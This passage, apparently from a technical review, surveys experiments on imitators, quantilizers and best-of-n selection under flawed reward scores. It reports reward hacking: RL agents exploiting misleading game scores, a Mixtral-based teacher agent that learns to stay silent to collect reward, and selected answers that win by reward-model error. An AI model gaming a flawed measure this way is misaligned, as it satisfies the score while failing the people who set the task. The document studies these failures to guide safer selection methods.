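Post-trained models can describe a distribution much better than they can sample from it. Across five tasks that tested this, GPT-4o's error was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it stated the probabilities. A developer could ask the model for the probabilities and use ordinary software to make the random choice. This is easy for a survey question with five answers, but a grid has too many possible plans to list.

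The difference helps to explain an apparently contradictory result. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models' predictions with the answers of large groups of people, on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every option equal probability and 100 is perfect. The best post-trained model scored 40.8 and the best pretrained model 15.9. But Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state percentages and read the pretrained models' probabilities directly. Best-of-n depends on the probabilities a model samples from, so the post-trained models' scores overstate their suitability for it. The pretrained models' low scores are more direct evidence of a problem. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning improves predictions when most people agree and makes them worse when people are divided.

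#### Fit to individual human choices

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's responses in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning, but the effect of instruction tuning grew across generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often.

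Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a clearer difference in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models on 10,050 human decisions. The pretrained version predicted the decisions better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained version in 22. In one-shot games and choices between lotteries, the post-trained versions usually did better. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models the behaviour people approve of, which predicts actual behaviour poorly once players start to retaliate or return favours. A grid manager's decisions over several years may be more like the repeated games. These comparisons used correlation, which doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low,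 so we can't calculate the ratio M/H from them.

Writing style provides similar evidence. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that pretrained models reused sentence structures from the previous turn in a conversation roughly as much as people do, while every instruction-tuned model reused them more.

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. On new tasks, it predicted people's behaviour better than the model it was trained from, by 0.28 standard deviations. A developer who wants a human base distribution could train a model the same way on records of trusted people's work.

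All these studies measure common responses, so they provide little evidence about rare harms. Ordinary post-training may reduce those harms, because it usually teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can still measure a post-trained model's harm rate and apply the cost bound, but can no longer argue that the model will be safe in untested situations on the grounds that it does what trusted people would do.

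## Experiments that put pressure on an imitator

Two experiments have tested the effect of pushing an imitator towards a high score on a flawed measure. Carey trained imitators and quantilizers on people's play in three simple games. Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change how the language model Mixtral converses, while limiting how far it could move from the original model. Neither experiment drew n samples from an imitator and kept the best, so both are indirect evidence about best-of-n.

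### Three games with misleading scores

Carey took three standard test environments for reinforcement learning and replaced the usual reward with a misleading score.

| Game | Recorded human games | Misleading score | True performance | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
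| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying upright and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing |

In Mountain Car, the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to reverse up the opposite hill first to gain speed. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The maximisers were reinforcement learning agents trained on the misleading scores. For Mountain Car, Carey chose a learning method that performs well when given the true reward, so the agent failed because of the misleading score, not because it couldn't learn the game.

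Carey played all the Mountain Car games. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper games in about four hours, which is less than four seconds per game, so many of them probably ended in an early fall. The pinball games came from a public collection of people playing Atari games.

For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by the misleading score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to predict the player's next action from the state of the game. This method is called behavioural cloning. The plain imitator learned from all the games in the same way. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper were tiny, with two layers of 20 units. The paper's methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its graph of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The strictest settings left very little to learn from:

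| Game | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 450 | 225 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper | 1,918 | 959 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 190 | 95 | 38 | 4 |

The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three games, but did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, while those with larger q were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong, because plain imitation was one of the baselines.

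Most of the advantage over the maximisers therefore came simply from copying people. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, a developer who ignored the score would have done better than one who quantilized.

### Why the theory favoured the wrong game

Carey's theorems give quantilizers a useful guarantee only when the hidden part of true performance has an upper limit. Video Pinball meets this condition, because the penalty for trapping the ball can lower true performance but never raise it. Mountain Car and Hopper do not meet it, even though the clear success was in Hopper.

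The result is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much hidden cost selection can add but doesn't guarantee that selection will raise the score. According to *When to use quantilization*, a companion post to the paper, one condition for beating imitation is that the score rises steeply enough among the better human actions to justify departing from ordinary behaviour. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the trained networks' scores rose as q fell, but in Video Pinball they showed no clear trend, so selection there carried its risks without reliably raising even the misleading score.

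The small number of pinball games probably contributed. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of human behaviour and copies the best part of it imperfectly, so it can do worse than an exact quantilizer is guaranteed to do. Luck may also have mattered. A high pinball score depends partly on how the ball bounces, and a network that copies a lucky player's button presses won't necessarily get the same bounces. I expect this to weaken selection in any task where the score of a single attempt is noisy.

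The people were not very good at Hopper, which left plenty of room for improvement, and those who leaned further forward also tended to perform better. Ranking by lean therefore picked out better games, although a maximiser could exploit the same score by falling forward. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee fits this pattern better than Carey's does, because it rests on the correlation between score and true value among ordinary outputs. Carey's conclusion also allows for the pattern, since it suggests that quantilization may be useful well beyond the cases with a guarantee when the score is close to what the designer wants.

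The Hopper quantilizer also departed from the theory by averaging predicted actions instead of drawing one at random. At each step, the network predicted whether the player would push each of three joints backwards, forwards or not at all, and Carey applied the average of the predicted pushes. If people push forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the average is no push, which perhaps no player would do in that position. The average can also be a half-strength push, which the players' controls did not allow. Taylor's bound requires random draws from human behaviour, so it does not cover this policy even if the network's predictions are perfect.

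### What the games say about best-of-n

Carey filtered the demonstrations before training, so the score never ranked the imitator's own output. Best-of-100 would instead train the imitator on all 3,835 Hopper games, run it 100 times and keep the run with the greatest lean. The imitator would have 100 times as much data as the q = 0.01 quantilizer, but the selected run might be one of its mistakes, because a robot that is falling forwards may well lean the most. Carey's experiment includes only the first procedure, so it can't show whether filtering before training protects against the imitator's errors. Comparing the two in the same games would test this and take few resources.

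It also can't show much about rare harm. The failures it measured were frequent enough to see in five training runs per setting.

### Training a teacher with a fixed KL budget

Cohen and colleagues' experiment is closer to current practice. Their imitator was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which its developer had trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a separate model, DistilBERT, rated from 0 to 1 how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

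Pleasing a student is a plausible goal for a teacher, since in ordinary conversations a happy student may well indicate good teaching. But the agent's reward was the sum of the ratings, and shorter exchanges leave room for more ratings.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual way of keeping such an agent close to its starting point, a constant penalty for each nat of divergence. They had difficulty setting the penalty, because the agent ignored a weak one as soon as it found a strategy with a high enough reward and never learned anything under a strong one. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of KL divergence from Mixtral for the entire conversation.

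At each token, the agent chooses what fraction of its remaining budget to use. The software mixes the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's, giving the agent just enough weight to reach the chosen divergence. If the agent uses none of its budget, the token comes from Mixtral unchanged. After each token, the software subtracts from the budget the logarithm of the ratio between the token's two probabilities. An agent can therefore follow Mixtral for most of the conversation and save its budget for a few important choices.

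Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned far less reward than the others. Training lasted six million steps, and each agent's budget rose to its final value over the first three million.

### The silent teacher

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to produce an empty line from the student, which DistilBERT rated as neutral, at 0.5. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one 8. A 256-token transcript then has room for 6 ordinary exchanges or 32 silent ones. Even if every ordinary exchange earns the maximum score of 1, the ordinary transcript earns only 6, while the silent one earns 16.

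These agents also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which saves tokens and so makes room for more rewards. The agents with 10 nats had too small a budget to make that switch or to guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

Mixtral predicts text from the text before it, so once a transcript contains a few empty replies, another empty reply becomes the likely continuation. Suppose it gives an empty reply a probability of 1% the first time, then 20%, 60%, 85% and 95%, and 99% from then on. For an agent that always stays silent, the first empty reply adds 4.6 nats to its KL divergence from Mixtral, the second adds 1.6, and each one after the fifth adds only 0.01. Thirty empty replies add 7.2 nats in total. If the probability had stayed at 1%, they would have added 138.

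Those probabilities are made up, but Cohen and colleagues measured the same pattern, with a large share of the total penalty coming from the first few replies. This resembles the switch in their theorem, where the agent incurs a one-time penalty for reaching a simple policy and little further penalty for staying with it. However, the experiment contained no unprecedented event. The agent created the unusual situation itself by writing the first few empty lines, which Mixtral then treated as evidence about the teacher.

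Cohen and colleagues tested whether the teaching was worse by asking GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to compare pairs of transcripts. The margins of error, between 2 and 5 percentage points, imply about 300 comparisons for each figure.

| Comparison | More optimised agent judged better | More optimised agent judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
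| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by 2026 standards, but a teacher ignoring a student is easy to judge. The damage was also minor. Cohen and colleagues say the silence would probably seem condescending, and they call the result bad but not catastrophic.

### Total budget or budget per token

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a small KL divergence per token, a figure developers often quote, means that an agent stays close to its starting point throughout a conversation. If so, a longer conversation should contain more odd replies but not a higher proportion of them. They retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the budget per token.

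| Total budget | Length in tokens | Budget per token | Share of empty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 256 | 0.039 nats | Moderate |
| 10 nats | 512 | 0.020 nats | About the same |
| 20 nats | 256 | 0.078 nats | High |
| 20 nats | 512 | 0.039 nats | Higher still |

Halving the budget per token did not make silence less common, and with 20 nats it made silence more common. The first and last rows have the same budget per token but very different behaviour, because an agent uses budget on the switch only once and every additional token comes after it.

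Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence, and I think they are right for any behaviour that sustains itself in this way. But if Mixtral gave a behaviour the same low probability every time, the divergence would keep growing with the length of the conversation.

The same reasoning explains why a constant penalty is hard to tune. Suppose switching to a bad strategy costs C nats once, the penalty is β points of reward per nat, and the strategy earns g extra points per token. Over T tokens, the switch pays when

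g × T > β × C

In the example of the silent teacher, silence earns 10 extra points over 256 tokens. It also incurs a one-time penalty of 10 points (10 nats at one point per nat), so the agent only breaks even. Over 512 tokens, silence earns 20 extra points, but the penalty is still 10. A penalty that works in short conversations can fail in long ones, although its effect on each token looks the same.

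*Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models from human feedback notes that some reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers omits the penalty, which removes even this restraint.

### How far the silent teacher is from real teachers

The budget limits the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues also estimate its divergence from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. If an agent always does something that people do in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, its divergence from people is more than 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one recorded conversation in 22,000 has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So they guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from people, even though it stays within 10 nats of Mixtral.

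A human rate of one in 22,000 implies a divergence of at least 10 nats only if nearly all the agent's transcripts show the behaviour. If half of them do, the bound falls to 4.3 nats, and guaranteeing 10 would require people to be silent less than about once in two billion conversations. The agents with a budget of 10 nats were only moderately successful at staying silent, so the argument depends on counting any transcript with repeated silences as showing the behaviour. For the agents with 20 nats, the threshold corresponding to one in 22,000 is one in 485 million, and nobody has much intuition about a rate that low.

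Nobody has counted the silent teachers in Mixtral's training data either. Text from the web may include damaged transcripts, or worksheets with blank lines for a pupil to fill in, from which a model could learn that empty lines follow empty lines. Mixtral may then imitate web text accurately and still imitate teachers poorly. This is a problem for a developer who wants the agent to act like a trusted person, whether or not Mixtral matches its training text, but more training on similar text would help only if it doesn't match. I find the conclusion about real teachers convincing, but the exact figure of 10 nats much less so.

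### From a KL budget to a number of samples

An agent with a KL budget can do things that best-of-n at an ordinary n cannot. The standard formula puts best-of-100 at 3.6 nats from the imitator. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, and 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion. If Mixtral wrote a mostly silent transcript once in 22,000 attempts, best-of-100 would return such a transcript less than 0.5% of the time, even if those transcripts always had the highest score. This is because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the imitator, whereas a KL budget sets no such cap.

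The experiment is therefore weak evidence against choosing once among 100 finished conversations, but it is more relevant to choosing repeatedly. Best-of-16 for each of the teacher's replies uses up to 1.8 nats per reply, so the total can pass 10 nats after six replies. Whether this would produce silence depends on the score. If the score rates only the student's next reply, a friendly remark scores higher than an empty line. If it estimates the total reward for the rest of the conversation, as in blockwise selection, the empty line may score higher, and each empty line selected makes another more likely to be sampled.

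The agents could also adjust their strategy over millions of steps, whereas best-of-n has to draw the complete behaviour by chance. A developer could run the missing comparison in the same set-up by drawing 10,000 conversations from Mixtral, ranking them by total reward and counting how many of the best ones are silent.

### Newer tests of quantilizers

Direct tests of quantilizers on language models are scarce. The closest is a project by Benjamin Kolb and four colleagues at the tenth AI Safety Camp, a research programme that ran from January to April 2025. They compared practical versions of quantilization with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, in one traditional reinforcement learning task and one language-model task. The quantilizers did better in both, but the published summary gives no figures and doesn't name the tasks or the models. The team used only two tasks because it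 had trouble finding ones with a suitable base distribution, so it is hard to say how general the result is.

Kolb's project proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, explains the planned method. It starts from a filter that accepts any output whose total reward r is at least β. Training by reinforcement learning works better with a smooth target than with a sudden pass or fail, so the proposal multiplies each output's base probability by

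σ((r − β)/α)

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α controls how gradual the rise is. As α shrinks, the rule approaches the original filter. In training, the change effectively caps the reward at about β, so the agent gains little from outputs that score far above it. This resembles the grid managers' decision not to count savings beyond 3%.

The smooth version would still cap how much any output's probability can rise relative to the base distribution. Since σ never exceeds 1, the probability can grow by at most a factor of one over the average of σ across that distribution. If the average is 1%, the cap is a factor of 100. However, the cap applies to the ideal solution, which a network trained by reinforcement learning only approximates. Drawing samples and ranking them takes more compute at deployment, but it enforces the cap automatically.

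Kolb also points out that when results depend partly on luck, accepting only high-scoring outcomes can favour a reckless policy that happened to succeed, because the filter treats good luck as if the agent had chosen it. For the grid, a plan with no reserve power might pass the filter in mild winters and fail in cold ones. Taylor's original quantilizer avoids this by ranking each action by its expected score. Kolb thought this would be infeasible once training splits a strategy into separate actions, and proposed a partial correction instead.

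For the language-model task, the proposal suggests measuring true quality with a larger reward model, but this misses rare harms, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. As of December 2026, there appears to be no detailed published experiment that runs a quantilizer on a language model and measures how often it produces a rare harm.

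## Experiments on drawing more samples from language models

Researchers have tested best-of-n much more often than quantilizers. They have mainly asked whether the selected answer keeps improving as n grows, or whether only its score does.

### Proxy and gold rewards

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, selected answers by proxy score, and treated the gold score as true quality. Their base model was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so it was close to a plain imitator.

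As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, taken from the standard formula for best-of-n, the gain in gold score follows

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with samples up to n = 60,000.

The curve is a parabola in d, so the gain returns to zero at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. If the peak is at n = 100, best-of-2 achieves 41% of the peak gain, best-of-10 achieves 86% and best-of-10,000 achieves 74%. The gain returns to zero at about 5 million samples. Stopping at best-of-10 would lose about a seventh of the peak gain but make the ratio cap ten times smaller.

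Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the base model made little difference to the decline. Base models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a better imitator doesn't make a flawed score much easier to exploit, but the comparison covers only two model sizes.

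The smooth curve is an average over many questions. One was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was about tornadoes and had a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer, so the gold model was evidently wrong about the riddle too. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out errors of this kind, where the labels differ from what people want.

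### Light and heavy tails

A score can contain a lot of error without causing quality to decline. Gao and colleagues proved that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, an answer's expected quality always rises with its score. Quality fell in their own experiments, so the errors in their proxy scores must have violated at least one of these assumptions.

The tail of the error is one possible reason. Kwa and colleagues proved how the tail affects a filter as its required score rises without limit, and the example below shows the same effect in best-of-n. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Score A is the true quality plus an independent normal error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Score B is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000 and at least 10 too high for the other one, whatever its quality. The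 chance that Score B's error is larger than x falls as 1/x³, which is a heavy tail. The table gives the average true quality of the selected answer.

| n | Perfect score | Score A (light tail) | Score B (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Under score A, the winner's score is half quality and half error, however large n is. Under score B, a batch of 100 usually contains no overrated answer, so the best answer wins. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of them always wins, usually the one with the largest error. Score B has the smaller mean squared error (0.3 against 1), and a developer who compared the two scores at n = 100 would choose it.

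The roughly normal scores that Kwa and colleagues found in 16,000 texts don't rule out an error like this, because a sample of that size would probably miss an error that affects one answer in 100,000. When they fed the same reward model random tokens, the evidence for light tails was ambiguous.

Heavy tails can't explain every decline. If the error is independent of quality, best-of-n does at least as well on average as a single sample, because a better answer always scores higher than a worse one with the same error. When best-of-n does worse than a single sample, the error must be related to quality, so that the highest-scoring answers tend to be worse than average.

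### Why the risk grows with n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the score has a root-mean-square error of ε over the base model's answers, and make no assumption about tails. Regret is how far a selection rule's average true quality falls below an ideal rule's, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their results depend on coverage, which is the average of the ratio S(x)/M(x) over the ideal rule's outputs and equals the χ² divergence plus 1. If 5% of the base model's answers are correct and the ideal rule picks among those in their original proportions, the ratio is 20 for every correct answer, so the coverage is 20. Lower coverage is better because it means the base model already produces good answers often.

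For coverage of at least 16, Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule has some case in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √coverage × ε

This is because the error can be concentrated on the answers where it does the most damage. An overall error of 0.1 allows an error of 0.45 on the 5% of answers that matter. With a coverage of 20, every rule then falls short by at least 0.11 in some case.

For best-of-n, the regret is at most proportional to

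coverage × ln(1/ε)/n + ε × √n

provided n is large enough compared with the coverage. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term comes from the ratio cap of n, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error on selected answers to √n times ε.

An adversary can come close to this limit by overrating answers that make up 1/n of the samples. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the adversary can overrate 1% of answers by 0.1 each, and a batch of 100 contains at least one of them 63% of the time.

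The best n balances the two terms and grows roughly as (coverage/ε)^(2/3). Even with this n, the regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all rules is proportional to ε. When ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n removes this gap in general. They add that a developer may be unable to tell where the decline starts, especially for an individual prompt.

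### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism which, like a quantilizer, separates the strength of selection from the number of samples:

S(x) = M(x) × max[(score(x) − λ)/β, 0]

The developer chooses β, and λ then takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule maximizes the average score minus a χ² penalty, and a larger β makes it more cautious. It is pessimistic about the score, whereas the pessimistic imitator is cautious about what people would do.

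For the four-plan grid, β = 1 gives λ = 3.83, and the rule returns plan D with probability 0.52, plan C with 0.43 and plan B with 0.05. Its ratio cap is 5.2, close to the quantilizer's cap at q = 0.2, but its factor rises linearly above the threshold λ instead of staying constant.

In practice, the software draws n samples to estimate λ, then uses rejection sampling. Drawing more samples brings the output closer to the distribution the formula defines. It doesn't change the formula, so the ratio cap stays at roughly the maximum score divided by β. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as n grows, and with the right β it matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

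Huang and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 grade-school arithmetic problems. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 answers from each base model and repeatedly drew batches of 8,192 from those answers. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single unselected answer for the smallest reward model (OASST) and the largest (ArmoRM).

| Base model | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, pessimistic |
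|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Changing the reward model affected the results far more than changing the selection rule. With OASST, best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection, so the reward model's errors can't have been independent of quality. The pessimistic rule avoided this loss but gained little. With ArmoRM, best-of-n still did well at 8,192 samples and beat the pessimistic rule, clearly in the case of Mistral-7B.

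The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule because the table uses the best β for each case but a fixed n for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that the two perform similarly once n is also tuned. Their theory predicts this for problems with right and wrong answers. On these problems, an ideal rule raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so its average probability ratio equals its largest, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. The pessimistic rule may have a clearer advantage on tasks where quality varies by degrees.

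### Finding where the decline starts

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible shapes for the curve of true quality against n:

- it keeps rising
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking
- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking
- it falls from the start.

In the second case, the hacking threshold is the n at which quality peaks. Suppose an answer's quality equals its score percentile up to the 95th, then drops in a straight line to zero at the very top. A single sample has an average quality of 0.48. The average quality of the selected answer peaks at 0.72 when n = 6, falls below that of a single sample beyond about 30 samples, and is 0.34 at n = 50.

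Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 answers to one prompt, where the score was misleading only for the top 5%. They compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which picks an answer from the batch at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where the developer tunes λ. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n did.

According to their theorem, the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too strong. Suppose answers have quality 1 if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and quality 0 otherwise. The average quality of the selected answer is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if quality turns at most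 once as the score percentile rises. Without that condition, a developer who finds one peak can't assume it is the only one.

The HedgeTune algorithm uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which average true quality stops rising. This is practical if an expensive judge can score the sample once, but harms too rare to appear in the sample don't affect the chosen n.

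Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and returns the best. The number is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The density of the winner's percentile u is

(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u−1))

This equals μ + 1 at the top of the ranking, so the ratio is capped at the average number of samples, as it is for best-of-n. The rule's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average percentile. Best-of-n is already close to that minimum, so the rule's main benefit is finer control. For example, a developer could select less strongly than best-of-2 by drawing 1.5 samples on average.

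In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. The base model was Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, and they scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true quality rose and then fell, tuning n or λ kept it at its peak. When the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, it was best not to select at all.

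### What more preference data can support

The height of the peak also depends on how many comparisons the developer used to train the score. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. In their model, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and M is the number of comparisons. A rule with KL divergence K from the base model can gain at most

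σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. The limit from data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best any rule can do is find the best of the relevant answers among those 2M.

If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by 24%. To use the extra data fully, K has to grow with ln M, so n has to grow roughly in proportion to M. To get the full 24%, the developer would have to draw about 100 times as many samples and accept a ratio cap about 100 times as large.

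Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in ln M worked about equally well, so the evidence that the peak score grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

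Their model explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proxy in their proof is the best estimate of quality given the data, and selecting more strongly on such an estimate never lowers expected quality. Real reward models are evidently less accurate estimates than the proof assumes.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make the reward model's score pessimistic about unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the base model. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score and then apply best-of-n as usual.

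The experiment used the assistant model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The small network was trained only on GSM8K answers, so the other two tasks also tested whether it generalized to other problems. The table gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
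| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points, so that it ended only 1.5 points below its peak. On the other two tasks, the best method ignored the reward model, OASST, and chose the most typical answer. Selecting by OASST's scores did more harm than good on those tasks, so the results are better evidence of how bad a score can be than of how to combine one with a penalty.

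Part of the gain came from formatting. The reward model ranked one long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though the answer ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a correct, properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. The choice of activations also mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict random features instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

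This method's weakness for safety is that it penalises unfamiliar answers, and harmful answers may be familiar. The small network learns from the base model's own output, so it will treat the base model's frequent mistakes as normal. It might also treat a plan to close the reserve power stations as normal if the plan is written in ordinary engineering language.

### Rare harm in these experiments

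Most of the newer experiments sample from post-trained assistants rather than imitators, and every experiment studied a fault in the score. None introduced a known error into the imitator and measured how much selection multiplied it.

These experiments also measured average quality, which rare harm barely affects. Suppose one answer in a million is disastrous and always gets the highest score. Best-of-8,192 would return such an answer on 0.8% of problems, or about eight of the thousand in GSM8K. Even if the grader marked all eight wrong, accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. A grader that checks only the final number would mark a disastrous answer correct if the number was right.
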